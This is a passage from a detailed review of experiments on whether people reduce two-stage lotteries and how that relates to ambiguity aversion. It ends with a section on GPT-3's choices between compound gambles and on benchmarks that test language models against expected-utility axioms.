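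Harrison and colleagues describe a 1991 test by Starmer and Sugden of whether people reduce the whole session like this. Eighty people answered two questions, each with a safe and a risky option, and played one of the two at random. Starmer and Sugden chose the lotteries so that taking the risky option only in the first question gave the same overall odds as taking it only in the second. People who reduced the whole session would be indifferent between these two patterns, so about equal numbers should choose each, but 32.5% chose one and 15% chose the other.

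The payment rule is therefore a problem for experiments on risk, but it's a poor explanation of the violations in the 40-question group. Someone who reduces the whole session is still indifferent between a compound lottery and its reduced form, because swapping one for the other leaves the overall odds unchanged. So is someone who treats each question separately and reduces within it. Neither would show a systematic preference in the direct pairs. More plausibly, the rule changes how hard people think, because a lottery with an expected payoff of $5 is worth only 12.5 cents on average if it has a 1-in-40 chance of counting.

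People can also violate reduction when every question is played for money. In such an experiment in 2012, Kaivanto and Kroll offered people a 10% chance of €100 in either one stage or two, and 80% chose the single-stage version.

### Giving up money for a single draw

Even a majority that large might only reflect a habit of breaking ties that way, so Kaivanto and Kroll's later experiments measured the preference in money. They used the St. Petersburg game, cut off after six tosses. Students could play it with a coin or with a single draw from an urn of 64 balls. Both forms have the same prizes and odds, and pay €8 on average.

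In the first experiment, the median certainty equivalent was €8 for the urn and €6 for the coin. The screen listed the overall probability of every prize for both forms, so difficulty multiplying probabilities can't explain the urn's higher value.

In the second experiment, 40 students chose between the two forms, and in most questions one form came with a sure bonus. Without a bonus, 90% chose the urn. That fell to 47.5% when the coin came with an extra €1 and 17.5% when it came with an extra €2. Nobody gave up €1 to get the coin. In a third experiment with smaller bonuses, 87.5% of another 40 students gave up 20 cents for the urn. Participants in these experiments were each paid for one randomly selected question, unlike those in the 2012 experiment.

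Some of this may come from a mistaken belief about coins. Psychologists have found that people expect heads to follow tails about 60% of the time. Someone who believes this will think that long runs of tails, which lead to the biggest prizes, are rarer than they are. Kaivanto and Kroll calculate that the six-toss game would be worth €6 to an expected-value maximiser who put the chance of heads after tails at about 58%. That person could satisfy the reduction axiom but have the wrong probabilities, although they would have to disregard the correct ones on the screen.

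This can't be the whole explanation. Kaivanto and Kroll also used a game that stops after two tosses and pays €4 on average. Even someone certain that heads follows tails would value it at €3, and so should give up at most €1 to play with the urn. But 10% of the students gave up €2.

### When people value two stages more highly

*An experimental test of reduction invariance* (Aydogan, Bleichrodt and Gao, 2016) found the opposite preference. It used series of choices to find 78 students' certainty equivalents for twelve two-stage gambles and six single draws, all with a prize of €200. In one two-stage gamble, the chances of passing the stages were 67% and 82%, which gave an overall chance of about 55%. The valuations of 47 students (60%) were in line with reduction. Nearly all the others valued the two-stage gambles more highly than single draws with about the same odds, and the evidence against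 reduction was very strong for the group as a whole.

The 60% figure is somewhat generous. A student counted as violating reduction only if the valuations differed by more than €2 in the same direction in at least seven of the twelve comparisons, so someone who overvalued six of the gambles would have passed.

The experiment's main purpose was to test a weaker condition called reduction invariance. Suppose someone finds a gamble with hurdles p and q exactly as good as a single draw with probability r, which may or may not equal pq. Under reduction invariance, a gamble with hurdles p² and q² is then exactly as good as a single draw with probability r², and the same goes for cubes. Anyone who reduces satisfies this, since r = pq implies r² = p²q². So does an agent that works backward with Prelec's formula. For that agent,

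(−ln r)^α = (−ln p)^α + (−ln q)^α

where α is the exponent in the formula, which was 0.65 in the earlier examples. Squaring the three probabilities doubles their logarithms. Both sides of the equation grow by a factor of 2^α, so it still holds.

About 60% of the students satisfied reduction invariance for squares, and about the same share did for cubes. Pooling all the tests, Aydogan and colleagues found that the data were about five times as likely if reduction invariance held as if it didn't. Most of the individual tests were inconclusive, and one gave strong evidence against it.

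Most of the students who violated reduction valued the two-hurdle gambles more than single draws with the same odds. A backward Prelec agent with α below 1 should do the opposite, because the equation then makes r smaller than pq. The students' average valuations of single draws were consistent with an α below 1, since they were above the expected value at low probabilities and below it at high ones. Backward valuation with these weights therefore can't explain why they valued the two-hurdle gambles more. Aydogan and colleagues suggest that a utility of gambling might, since the compound form lets people gamble twice.

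### Watching people read a lottery

To observe directly how people value lotteries, Hajimoladarvish and Shashidhara tracked the eyes of 73 students in India as they looked at lotteries drawn as decision trees and typed in what each was worth to them. Someone who works backward should look at the second-stage prizes and probabilities before the first-stage probability. This order appeared in only about 8% to 12% of trials. The students usually looked at the first-stage probability early, which Hajimoladarvish and Shashidhara take as evidence that the students worked forward, as the reduction axiom suggests.

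I'd expect readers of a tree to look first at where it starts, whatever they do with the numbers afterwards.

The order in which people read numbers is weak evidence of how they combine them. The first-stage probability was always to the left of the prizes it led to, and people mostly looked first at whatever was in the middle of the screen. A follow-up with mirrored trees gave similar results, but it had only eight participants. The students' valuations don't reveal the order either, because they were close to expected value on average, and an expected-value maximiser gets the same answer working forward or backward.

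Hajimoladarvish and Shashidhara used students' valuations to infer how each student would choose between pairs of lotteries, and 78% of the inferred choices were consistent with reduction. But the students valued compound lotteries at 2,457 on average and the reduced forms at 2,318, a compound-risk premium of −139, or about 6% of the reduced forms' value. The stakes were hypothetical, and the students always saw the reduced forms last, so the order may account for some of the gap.

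These two results are compatible because a consistency test misses small premiums. Someone who values a compound lottery at 106 and its reduced form at 100 will choose consistently against any third lottery worth less than 100 or more than 106, so the violation will show up only if the third lottery's value falls in between. Hajimoladarvish and Shashidhara note the same pattern in earlier studies, where researchers who tested the consistency of choices tended to support reduction and those who compared certainty equivalents tended to reject it.

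### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments disagree about the direction of the preference as well as its size.

| Experiment | Gambles | Payment | Form people favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison and colleagues, 40 questions | Coin flips with double or nothing | One question in 40 | Compound on average, but it varied by pair |
| Harrison and colleagues, one question | The same | Every question | No significant preference |
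| Kaivanto and Kroll, 2012 | 10% chance of €100 | Every question | Reduced |
| Kaivanto and Kroll, St. Petersburg | Up to two or six tosses | One question per person | Reduced |
| Aydogan and colleagues | Two hurdles for €200 | One question for 10 of the students | Compound, among those who deviated |
| Hajimoladarvish and Shashidhara | Two-stage decision trees | None | Compound, by about 6% |

How common violations are depends heavily on what counts as one. In Kaivanto and Kroll's six-toss game, nearly everyone favoured the urn when it was free, but only about half gave up €1 for it. About 40% of the students in Aydogan and colleagues' study deviated in most comparisons. In the eye-tracking study, students valued the two forms differently 62% of the time, but the difference was statistically significant for only 13 of the 73 students. A substantial minority of people seem to have a measurable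 preference, and many others are close to indifferent.

Complexity explains part of the disagreement. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido found in 2015 that people disliked compound lotteries, and Aydogan and colleagues suggest this was partly because the gambles were harder to reduce. Kaivanto and Kroll's results also fit this explanation, since 25% of students gave up €1 to avoid the two-toss game and 47.5% to avoid the six-toss game. But 80% of people avoided a 10% chance presented in two stages, even though it is not complicated.

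Real money may also matter. Harrison and colleagues review a 1997 experiment in which Beattie and Loomes offered four gambles, two of which paid only after a run of heads. More than a third of people chose one of those two when the question was hypothetical, but only 1 in 12 did when it was the one question they were paid for. But the two compound gambles were also the riskiest of the four, so people may simply have become more cautious with real money.

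Another possibility is that people like compound lotteries more when they take part in the draws. Harrison and colleagues had people roll the dice and toss the coin themselves, and Aydogan and colleagues had the winners of their payment draw pick the balls. Both found some preference for the compound form. Kaivanto and Kroll deliberately kept people away from the coin and the urn, and found a preference for the reduced form. They suggest that excitement and a feeling of control explain why Maya Bar-Hillel's subjects, who took part in the draws, preferred compound lotteries in 1973. But Budescu and Fischer also let people take part in 2001, and their subjects preferred the reduced form. Some of those subjects said that more stages were more fun, while others found them stressful or wanted an immediate answer.

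## How human ambiguity aversion relates to compound risk

People might avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn because they misjudge gambles with several stages. A bet on that urn is a compound lottery for anyone with a second-order belief about its contents. For example, if the urn holds ten balls and all eleven mixes of red and black are equally likely, the overall chance of drawing red is 0.5. If the belief favours one colour, the bettor can pick that colour and have a better than even chance of winning. So an agent that reduces compound lotteries has no reason to avoid the urn.

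Some people may avoid the unknown urn for reasons other than failing to reduce a compound lottery. They may have no second-order belief, or they may trust a stated probability more than their own guess. Theories of ambiguity aversion differ on whether failure to reduce explains the choice, so they also differ on compound lotteries with known odds.

### Theories that tie ambiguity aversion to failed reduction

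Segal's 1987 model treats the unknown urn as a compound lottery, which the agent values backward with distorted probabilities. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, illustrates it with an agent who thinks the urn is all red with probability α, all black with the same probability, and evenly split otherwise. If the agent values money at face value and weights probabilities with a function f, a bet on red that pays 100 is worth

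100 × [f(0.5) × f(1 − α) + (1 − f(0.5)) × f(α)]

A ticket for the evenly split urn is worth 100 × f(0.5). The agent gets at least that much with probability 1 − α, and gets the full 100 with probability α.

The agent that squares probabilities values a bet on the known urn at 25. It values a bet on the unknown urn at only 18.75 if α is 0.25, but at 25 if α is 0.5, because the urn must then be all one colour. All the uncertainty is then in the first stage, and Segal's agent values the bet the same whether the uncertainty is all in the first stage or all in the second.

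Kyoungwon Seo's 2009 model also ties the two attitudes together, but it keeps expected utility at each stage and lets the agent be more averse to risk in the first stage than in the second. *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, 2018) compares its predictions with Segal's. Seo's agent likes the all-one-colour urn least because the first stage alone determines the outcome. In both models, an agent that reduces compound lotteries is ambiguity neutral.

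### Theories that keep them apart

The smooth model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, values a bet as

V = Σₘ μ(m) · φ( Σₛ p(s|m) · u(xₛ) )

Here m is a possible composition of the urn, and μ(m) is the probability the agent assigns to it. The inner sum is the expected utility of the bet if m is the true composition. The agent applies φ to that expected utility before averaging over compositions. If φ flattens out as its input grows, a bad composition lowers the bet's value to the agent more than an equally good one raises it, so the agent is ambiguity averse.

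Suppose the agent values money at face value, φ is the square root, and the urn is equally likely to be 80% red or 20% red. A bet on red pays 100.

1. The expected payoff is 80 for one composition and 20 for the other.
2. Their square roots are 8.94 and 4.47.
3. The average of these is 6.71.
4. Squaring that gives a certainty equivalent of 45.

The agent would pay 50 for a bet on the known urn, so it gives up 5 to avoid the unknown one.

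Seo's model uses the same formula, but the two models differ when a fair coin openly decides whether the urn is 80% or 20% red. Seo's agent still pays 45. In the usual reading of the smooth model, φ applies only to the agent's own uncertain beliefs, so the agent reduces the coin flip and the draw to a 50% chance and pays 50. Klibanoff himself takes this view in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, 2015), which points out that the smooth model does not require people to fail to reduce known odds. Halevy notes that the model's formula would still permit such failures.

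In maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1989, the agent has a set of probabilities in mind rather than a single second-order belief, and it judges each bet by the least favourable probability in the set. If it thinks the chance of red is between 40% and 60%, it values a bet on red as if the chance of winning were 40%, and it values a bet on black the same way. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms require expected utility whenever the odds are known, so their agent reduces compound lotteries. Later versions whose axioms don't involve known odds make no prediction about compound lotteries.

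The table shows what each theory implies for a bet of 100 on four urns. In the first three rows, the agent thinks all compositions of the unknown urn are equally likely.

| Theory | Known 5–5 urn | Random number of red balls, 0 to 10 | All red or all black, even odds | Unknown urn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segal, squared weights | 25 | 16.8 | 25 | 16.8 |
| Seo, φ the square root | 50 | 41.7 | 25 | 41.7 |
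| Smooth model, φ the square root | 50 | 50 | 50 | 41.7 |
| Maxmin, 40% to 60% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |

### Halevy's four urns

Halevy had people price bets on these four urns, using ten balls in each. For the second column of the table, he set the number of red balls by drawing one of eleven tickets numbered 0 to 10. For the third column, he used only the tickets 0 and 10.

Participants chose a colour for each urn and won $2 Canadian if they were right. Before any draw, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The computer then made a random offer between $0 and $2. If the offer was above the named price, the participant received the offer, and otherwise they played the bet. An expected-utility maximiser does best under this rule by naming the bet's certainty equivalent. Halevy paid out on all four urns, which avoided the extra stage that paying for one random question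 would add. But the random offer also adds a stage, and Segal showed in 1988 that it can distort the prices named by people who violate reduction.

The first round had 104 participants. Another 38 took part in a second round with $20 prizes, physical beads instead of computerised draws, and practice at naming prices for a $2 coin and a pen. The average prices in the first round were $1.06 for the known urn, $0.88 for the unknown urn, $0.93 for the eleven-ticket urn and $0.95 for the two-ticket urn. The average prices ranked in the same order in the second round.

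Halevy counted participants as reducing compound lotteries if they gave the same price for all three urns with known odds, and as ambiguity neutral if they gave the same price for the known and unknown urns. The two rounds together look like this:

| | Reduced | Did not reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity neutral | 22 | 6 |
| Not ambiguity neutral | 1 | 113 |

If the two attitudes were unrelated, only four or five people would have shown both. Halevy concluded that the failure to reduce compound lotteries is "the underlying factor of the Ellsberg paradox".

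The table makes the link look stronger than the evidence warrants. Seventeen of the 22 people in the top left cell priced every bet at exactly half the prize. They may have been maximising expected value or just picking a round number. Halevy reports that the association remains significant without them, but that leaves only six people who reduced compound lotteries, five of them ambiguity neutral. Both tests also use the price a person gives for the known urn, so a careless price there will make them seem to violate reduction and to have an attitude to ambiguity, even if neither is true.

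Halevy's second analysis avoids this problem. He sorted people by how they ranked the three urns with known odds, ignoring their price for the unknown urn. Twenty-five people fitted expected utility and one fitted maxmin. He assigned 58 to Segal's model, which predicts equal prices for the known urn and the two-ticket urn but a different price for the eleven-ticket urn. He assigned another 58 to models in which prices steadily fall or rise as more of the uncertainty moves to the first stage.

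He then compared two gaps that have no price in common, the unknown urn's price minus the known urn's and the two-ticket urn's price minus the eleven-ticket urn's. In Segal's model, people who dislike the unknown urn should prefer two tickets to eleven, so the gaps should move in opposite directions. Their correlation was −0.62 in the first round and −0.77 in the second. In the other group, the gaps should move together, and the correlations were 0.45 and 0.59. These correlations are better evidence than the four-cell table that people's attitudes to known and unknown urns are related. Across all participants, the opposite patterns nearly cancelled out, so a simple average can miss the relationship.

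### When inconsistency looks like ambiguity aversion

Halevy's sorting required some judgement because 47 of the 142 participants ranked the urns in a way that fitted none of the theories exactly. He treated their rankings as noisy versions of a pattern that did fit and assigned each person to the closest theory.

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, warn that researchers using this kind of classification can mistake more basic inconsistencies for attitudes to ambiguity, citing Halevy's study as an example. They reanalysed an experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget among three accounts 50 times. Only one account would pay out each time. The first had a known one-third chance of being that account, and the other two shared the remaining two thirds in unknown proportions. The cost of putting money in each account changed from round to round.

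Before examining ambiguity, Dembo and colleagues tested whether any stable ranking of the options could explain each person's choices. It could for only 20 of the 154 people. The others contradicted themselves at least once, whatever their attitudes to risk or ambiguity. Dembo and colleagues therefore scored each person by how much of the budget these contradictions wasted. A score of 0.9 means that up to 10% was wasted.

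By this measure, expected utility described people about as well here as in a matching experiment where all three probabilities were known. Much of the apparent departure from expected utility under ambiguity therefore has nothing to do with ambiguity, but this doesn't account for all of it. Only 29% of people scored above 0.9 when Dembo and colleagues required their choices to fit expected utility, compared with 68% when they allowed the probabilities of the two uncertain accounts to vary from choice to choice. When they used the better of two specific explanations for each person, one of which was a model of ambiguity aversion, 50% scored above 0.9.

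This means that an unusual set of prices for Halevy's four bets is weak evidence about which theory describes a person. It doesn't refute Halevy, whose design gave far less opportunity to check for consistency.

### A weaker link

Abdellaoui and colleagues repeated Halevy's comparison with 115 students in France and prizes of €50. To fill the unknown urn, a participant blindly drew two balls from a bag of twelve balls of undisclosed colours. One of the three compound lotteries used the same procedure with a bag whose colours were visible, so it differed from the unknown urn only in that participants knew the colours in the bag.

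Seventeen students valued the simple gamble and all three compound lotteries equally. Four of these 17 were ambiguity averse, compared with one of 23 in Halevy's data. Of the 30 ambiguity-neutral students, 17 did not value all four equally, compared with six of 28 in Halevy's data. The second difference is more convincing because the first rests on very few people.

All four students who reduced compound lotteries but were still ambiguity averse were among the 75 advanced engineering students from an elite school. About 15% of both the engineers and the other 40 students reduced compound lotteries, and fewer of the engineers were ambiguity neutral. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that the link between ambiguity aversion and failure to reduce compound lotteries is weaker among people with strong quantitative training. But only 11 engineers and six other students reduced them. If the true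 rate of ambiguity aversion among such students were four in 11 in both groups, there would still be a 7% chance of finding none among the other six.

In a separate study of 94 students by Abdellaoui and colleagues, the average compound-risk premium rose with the chance of winning, from €0.36 at 1 in 12 to €1.20 at 1 in 2 and €2.23 at 11 in 12. People also become more averse to both ambiguity and simple risks as winning gets more likely, so the similarity between compound risk and ambiguity may not reflect a cause specific to those two. Abdellaoui and colleagues explain all three patterns as insensitivity to changes in probability, which is greater for compound lotteries than for simple ones.

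Order also mattered, since the premium clearly rose with the chance of winning only among students who valued the compound lotteries before the simple ones. The other students may have copied their values for the simple lotteries when they reached the compound ones.

### Making the compound lottery easy

If people avoid compound lotteries because the odds are hard to work out, the link between this avoidance and ambiguity aversion should be weaker when the lottery is easier. Berger and Bosetti tested this in *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) with 189 students in Milan. A coin flip decided whether an urn held only red balls or only black ones, so there were no probabilities to multiply. The students could choose this urn, choose one with 50 red and 50 black balls, or say they were indifferent.

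In the study, 71% of the students were indifferent between the 50–50 urn and the coin-flip urn, but only 21% were indifferent between the 50–50 urn and an unknown one. Of the 134 students who were indifferent in the first comparison, just 32 were ambiguity neutral. Berger and Bosetti could not rule out that attitudes toward compound risk and ambiguity were unrelated.

They also offered an urn that one "expert" said held only red balls and another said held only black. These were the same two possible compositions as in the coin-flip urn, but nobody gave the odds of either expert being right. Only 31% of students were indifferent between this urn and the 50–50 one. Students' attitudes to the experts' urn predicted their attitudes to the unknown urn much better than their attitudes to the coin-flip urn did.

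Berger and Bosetti repeated the choices with 91 participants at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris, nearly half of them climate negotiators. Just over half were indifferent to the coin flip, and 69% were not ambiguity neutral. This time the two attitudes were related, but the experts' urn was again the better predictor.

These results count against Seo's theory, which predicts that an ambiguity-averse person will dislike the coin-flip urn most. They are much weaker evidence about Segal's theory. An agent in Segal's theory violates reduction but is still indifferent between the coin-flip urn and the 50–50 urn, because all the uncertainty in each urn lies in one stage. Some of the 134 students who appeared to reduce may have been such agents.

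In *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, 125 students bet on decks of cards for €20. In the easy version, the deck was all red or all black, and in the hard version it was 25% or 75% red. In both versions, the two possible decks were sometimes equally likely and sometimes had unknown odds. A third set of bets added the possibility that the deck had some other composition. Aydogan and colleagues call these three layers risk, model uncertainty and model misspecification.

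On average, the students paid no premium to avoid the easy compound lottery, but they did pay to avoid the hard one. When the odds of each deck were unknown, they paid to avoid even the easy version. Of the 37 students who reduced both compound lotteries, 22 were ambiguity neutral. Of the 32 who treated both versions with unknown odds like a simple gamble, 25 were ambiguity neutral. When other compositions were also possible, the share rose again, to 22 of 25, though this last increase could easily be chance.

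Aydogan and colleagues also found a significant link between reducing compound lotteries and ambiguity neutrality among the 40 students with low numeracy but not among the 55 with high numeracy. In the low-numeracy group, 69% of those who reduced were ambiguity neutral, compared with 22% of those who didn't. In the high-numeracy group, the figures were 57% and 35%. Students who reduced were more often ambiguity neutral in both groups, and the samples are too small to show that the strength of the link differs between them.

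### People who price risk for a living

In *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti (2023) ran a sharper test of the effect of training by giving similar bets to 84 actuaries and related professionals at a congress in Berlin. They compared these professionals with the same 125 students who took part in *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, so the student results don't independently confirm that study's findings.

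The actuaries were as averse to ambiguity as the students. On average, each group gave up 19% of the value of a bet to avoid a deck of unknown composition. The students also gave up 14% to avoid the harder compound lottery, but the actuaries gave up only 2%. Among students, the compound-lottery premium had a correlation of 0.48 with the ambiguity premium. Among actuaries, the correlation was 0.11, which is not distinguishable from zero.

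Aydogan and colleagues conclude that mathematically sophisticated people are still ambiguity averse, but that their ambiguity aversion is no longer strongly related to how they treat compound risk. The first conclusion is convincing because actuaries know how to multiply probabilities, so their dislike of the unknown deck probably doesn't come from errors in arithmetic.

The second half holds for the size of the premiums but not for who has one. Actuaries who failed to reduce were far more likely not to be ambiguity neutral. Ten of the 84 actuaries gave inconsistent answers to at least one question. Among the other 74, 20 of the 21 who failed to reduce were not ambiguity neutral, compared with 15 of the 53 who reduced (28%). Part of this association may again come from the shared benchmark, since someone who values the simple gamble carelessly will fail both tests. Part may also come from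 actuaries who priced every bet at its expected value.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The actuaries were about twice as old as the students and played for €200 rather than €20, with a one-in-ten chance of payment.

| Study | Reducers who were ambiguity neutral | Ambiguity-neutral people who reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Halevy | 22 of 23 | 22 of 28 |
| Abdellaoui and colleagues | 13 of 17 | 13 of 30 |
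| Berger and Bosetti, students | 32 of 134 | 32 of 39 |
| *Three Layers of Uncertainty* | 22 of 37 | 22 of 40 |
| *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, actuaries | 38 of 53 | 38 of 39 |

These figures depend heavily on the lottery used. Berger and Bosetti's first figure is so low because reducing an easy lottery only weakly predicts how someone will treat an urn with unknown contents.

### Two balls from the same urn

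An agent that reduces perfectly can still have a good reason to avoid an unknown urn if it must bet on the urn more than once. Halevy, with Vincent Feltkamp, worked out the case of two draws. The agent picks one colour, draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and each correct ball pays 100. The average payoff is 100 for every urn with known odds in Halevy's experiment, but the spread differs:

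| Urn | Chance of 200 | Chance of 100 | Chance of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known 5–5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Eleven tickets | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Two tickets | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

An agent that has square-root utility and satisfies the reduction axiom values these bets at about 73, 63 and 50 because it is risk-averse. The unknown urn is likewise riskier than the known one, because a bad composition lowers the odds of winning on both draws. Halevy and Feltkamp suggest that people learn a sensible rule from repeated bets like these and then apply it to single draws, where it doesn't make sense.

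A different two-ball gamble turns the unknown composition into an advantage. Suppose the bet pays 100 if the two balls match, whatever their colour. If a share p of the balls is red, the chance of winning is

p² + (1 − p)²

The chance of winning is 50% for an evenly split urn, 58% if three balls in ten are red, and 100% if all the balls are the same colour, and it is never below 50%. All four theories of ambiguity aversion therefore predict that people will like this bet at least as much as a plain 50% chance of 100. No composition is unfavourable, so someone who still prefers the plain bet cannot be guarding against one. They may simply dislike not knowing the odds, or they may not have worked out the formula. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to write the chance of winning next to each possible composition.

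### One attitude or two

The largest study, *Ellsberg meets Keynes at an urn* (Chew, Miao and Zhong, 2023), measured attitudes toward ambiguity and compound risk among more than 2,000 students in Singapore. The ambiguity premium and the compound-risk premium were strongly correlated (0.83 after correction for measurement error). The results held up among more than 1,000 students in Beijing, and they differed little between students with higher and lower scores on a test of abstract reasoning.

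The same students also bet on whether the last digit of a city's past temperature was odd or even. This bet has no stated stages, and its odds are very close to 50–50 whatever one knows about the weather. Yet about two thirds of students valued it differently from a 50–50 draw of cards. Their premium for it correlated with their ambiguity premium (0.58) and their compound-risk premium (0.66). Chew and colleagues infer that attitudes to different kinds of uncertainty share a common component. Because they measured every premium against the same card draw, errors in valuing that draw could account for some of the correlation.

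If the common component is real, difficulty with arithmetic can't fully explain it, because the temperature bet requires no multiplication. Arithmetic does seem to matter specifically for compound lotteries. In a 2016 experiment reviewed in *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, Sasha Prokosheva found that children with higher arithmetic scores were more likely to reduce compound lotteries, but no more likely to be ambiguity neutral. But Armantier and Treich found a close association between ambiguity aversion and aversion to gambles whose known odds are hard to compute.

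Teaching people to reduce compound lotteries is a more direct test. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite a 2012 result of Halevy's in which 20% to 30% of subjects were still not ambiguity neutral after learning how to do this. Failed reduction cannot fully explain those subjects' attitudes. But 80% of subjects were not ambiguity neutral in Halevy's 2007 experiment, so the lessons may have changed the way many others thought about the unknown urn.

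The evidence favours treating ambiguity aversion and aversion to compound risk as separate attitudes that overlap. A dislike of complexity probably explains part of the overlap, mainly among people without training in probability. The rest of ambiguity aversion looks like a response to not being told the odds, and it is often found even in people who can reduce compound lotteries correctly.

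## What language models do with two-stage gambles, and how to test them

In 2022, GPT-3 answered Kahneman and Tversky's two-stage game and its reduced form. Its answers differed between the two versions about as much as people's did, but in the opposite direction.

### GPT-3's answers

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, asked the largest GPT-3 model 17 questions based on Kahneman and Tversky's. Each question had two options, F and J. They presented the options in both orders, set the temperature to 1 and recorded the probability that GPT-3 would pick F. In the three questions below, F was the riskier option.

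| Version | Riskier option | Safer option | GPT-3 chose the riskier | People chose the riskier (1979) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced form | 20% chance of 4,000 | 25% chance of 3,000 | 22% | 65% |
| Two-stage game | 25% chance of an 80% chance of 4,000 | 25% chance of a sure 3,000 | 67% | 22% |
| Second stage alone | 80% chance of 4,000 | Sure 3,000 | 28% | 20% |

Binz and Schulz compared versions by their log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are zero for an even split:

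- For the reduced form, ln(0.223 / 0.777) ≈ −1.25.
- For the two-stage game, ln(0.668 / 0.332) ≈ 0.70.
- Subtracting the second from the first gives about −1.9.

GPT-3's odds of picking the riskier option were therefore seven times as high in the two-stage game. The same subtraction gives about +1.9 for the people in Kahneman and Tversky's study.

In the published version of their paper (2023), Binz and Schulz list the isolation effect among the biases that GPT-3 did not show. This is true on their scale, where only a positive number counts as a human-like bias. But GPT-3 violated reduction about as strongly as people do, and a reader could easily take the listing to mean that it treated the two-stage and single-stage forms alike.

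GPT-3 wasn't ignoring the first stage either. It chose the sure 3,000 in 72% of cases when the choice was presented alone, but in only 33% when the same two options, in the same words, followed a description of the first stage. An agent that discards the shared stage would answer both questions the same way. So would one that values gambles backward, because compound independence requires anyone who prefers the sure money to the alternative to also prefer a 25% chance of the money to a 25% chance of the alternative. If we treat the likelier answer as GPT-3's preference, the model satisfied the independence axiom on the two simple choices by taking the safer option each time. But it violated both reduction and compound independence in the two-stage game, which neither a forward nor a backward agent would do.

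The wording of the two-stage question may explain GPT-3's choice better than the two-stage structure does. In the three questions, out of 17, that had GPT-3 imagine playing a game, it picked the riskier option 67%, 52% and 62% of the time. In each of the eight other questions about gains, it did so at most half the time. Mentioning a game may have made GPT-3 more likely to pick the riskier option. Testing this would require presenting the one-stage choice as a game too.

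This result comes from one pair of questions and one old model, GPT-3. Elsewhere in the paper, small changes to a question easily changed the model's answer. When Binz and Schulz reordered the cards in a famous logic puzzle, for example, it went from the right answer to a wrong one. On more than 13,000 simple gambles, it did better than chance but worse than people.

Binz and Schulz warn that GPT-3's training data may have included well-known psychology problems. Memorisation is a poor explanation of the two-stage result, though, because a model reproducing typical human answers should have favoured the sure money. Memorisation could still have affected GPT-3's answers to the two simple choices.

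GPT-3 did better on another task with two stages of chance. In each round, it chose one of two spaceships, each bound for a different planet. The spaceship reached its planet with probability 70% and otherwise landed on the other one. GPT-3 then traded with an alien for either treasure or junk. A player who finds treasure after landing on the wrong planet should switch spaceships next time, because the other spaceship usually goes to that planet. GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its choice then, so it seems to have combined the odds of the first stage with what it had learned about the second. But the task had no one-stage version to compare, so it doesn't show whether GPT-3 would have valued the two forms equally.

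No later study seems to have repeated the two-stage question and its reduced form on another model. No one seems to have given models Halevy's four urns or a battery like that of Harrison and colleagues, either. A rerun might exist under another name, since psychologists also call the human pattern the pseudocertainty effect. The evidence on reduction appears to be entirely indirect for the models in use at the end of 2026.

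### Why tests of the axioms leave reduction out

Researchers have tested newer models on the axioms of expected utility theory, but usually on a list that doesn't include reduction. A widely used version of the axioms, by the economist Niels Erik Jensen, defines a lottery over lotteries as the weighted sum of their probabilities, so a questionnaire based only on his axioms wouldn't test reduction. *A new axiomatization for likelihood gambles* (2012) remarks that this identity was made a definition because it seemed too basic to be an axiom "open for debate". *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) still reduces compound lotteries by definition, even though its subject is how complexity affects choice.

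*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) is one of the largest such questionnaires. It divides economic rationality into 64 elements and includes prompts for 49 of them. Of the 14 models tested, GPT-4 Turbo performed best. Two of the elements, transitivity and independence, are axioms about lotteries.

Their "independence" differs from the independence axiom. In their example, a traveller chooses between an 80% chance of sun at the beach and a 45% chance of good snow at a ski resort. The traveller then learns of a third option, a 67% chance of sun at a beach, and chooses again. Adding a worse beach holiday shouldn't change anyone's preference between the first two options. This is a reasonable requirement for a model, but unlike the independence axiom, it doesn't involve mixing lotteries.

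STEER comes closest to testing the independence axiom in a question about cognitive biases. The question offers a choice between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45, then a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. The first choice corresponds to the second stage of Kahneman and Tversky's game, and the second corresponds to the game's reduced form. Adding a question in which the player has a 25% chance of reaching the first choice would make this a test of reduction as well.

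STEER's format would make it awkward to ask directly about a compound lottery and its reduced form, because every question has exactly one correct answer and an agent that satisfies reduction can pick either form. Where the axioms don't settle an answer, Raman and colleagues count the risk-neutral one as correct. An expected-value maximiser would therefore do very well on the lottery questions, and it would also satisfy reduction. But a high score doesn't show that a model maximises expected value, since the model could get every simple lottery right and still misjudge a two-stage gamble.

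*Sparks of Rationality* tests the independence axiom with mixtures, but it reduces them before presenting them to the model. In its printed example, option A offers a 67% chance of $30, option B offers a 67% chance of $20, and both pay $10 otherwise. The prompt also includes an instruction to maximise monetary gain. Even the Prelec agent, which violates independence in other choices, would pick A here, because A offers the same chance of a bigger prize. Questions like this mainly test whether a model can recognise a plainly better option.

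A harder independence test wouldn't show whether a model reduces compound lotteries, because Segal proved that reduction is compatible with any preferences over simple lotteries. But it would help us interpret a two-stage test. A model that violates independence must also violate reduction or compound independence, and a two-stage question can show which. A model that satisfies independence but violates compound independence, as GPT-3 seemed to, must also violate reduction. However, the agent that cares when uncertainty resolves can violate reduction while satisfying both forms of independence.

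### Shortening the St. Petersburg game

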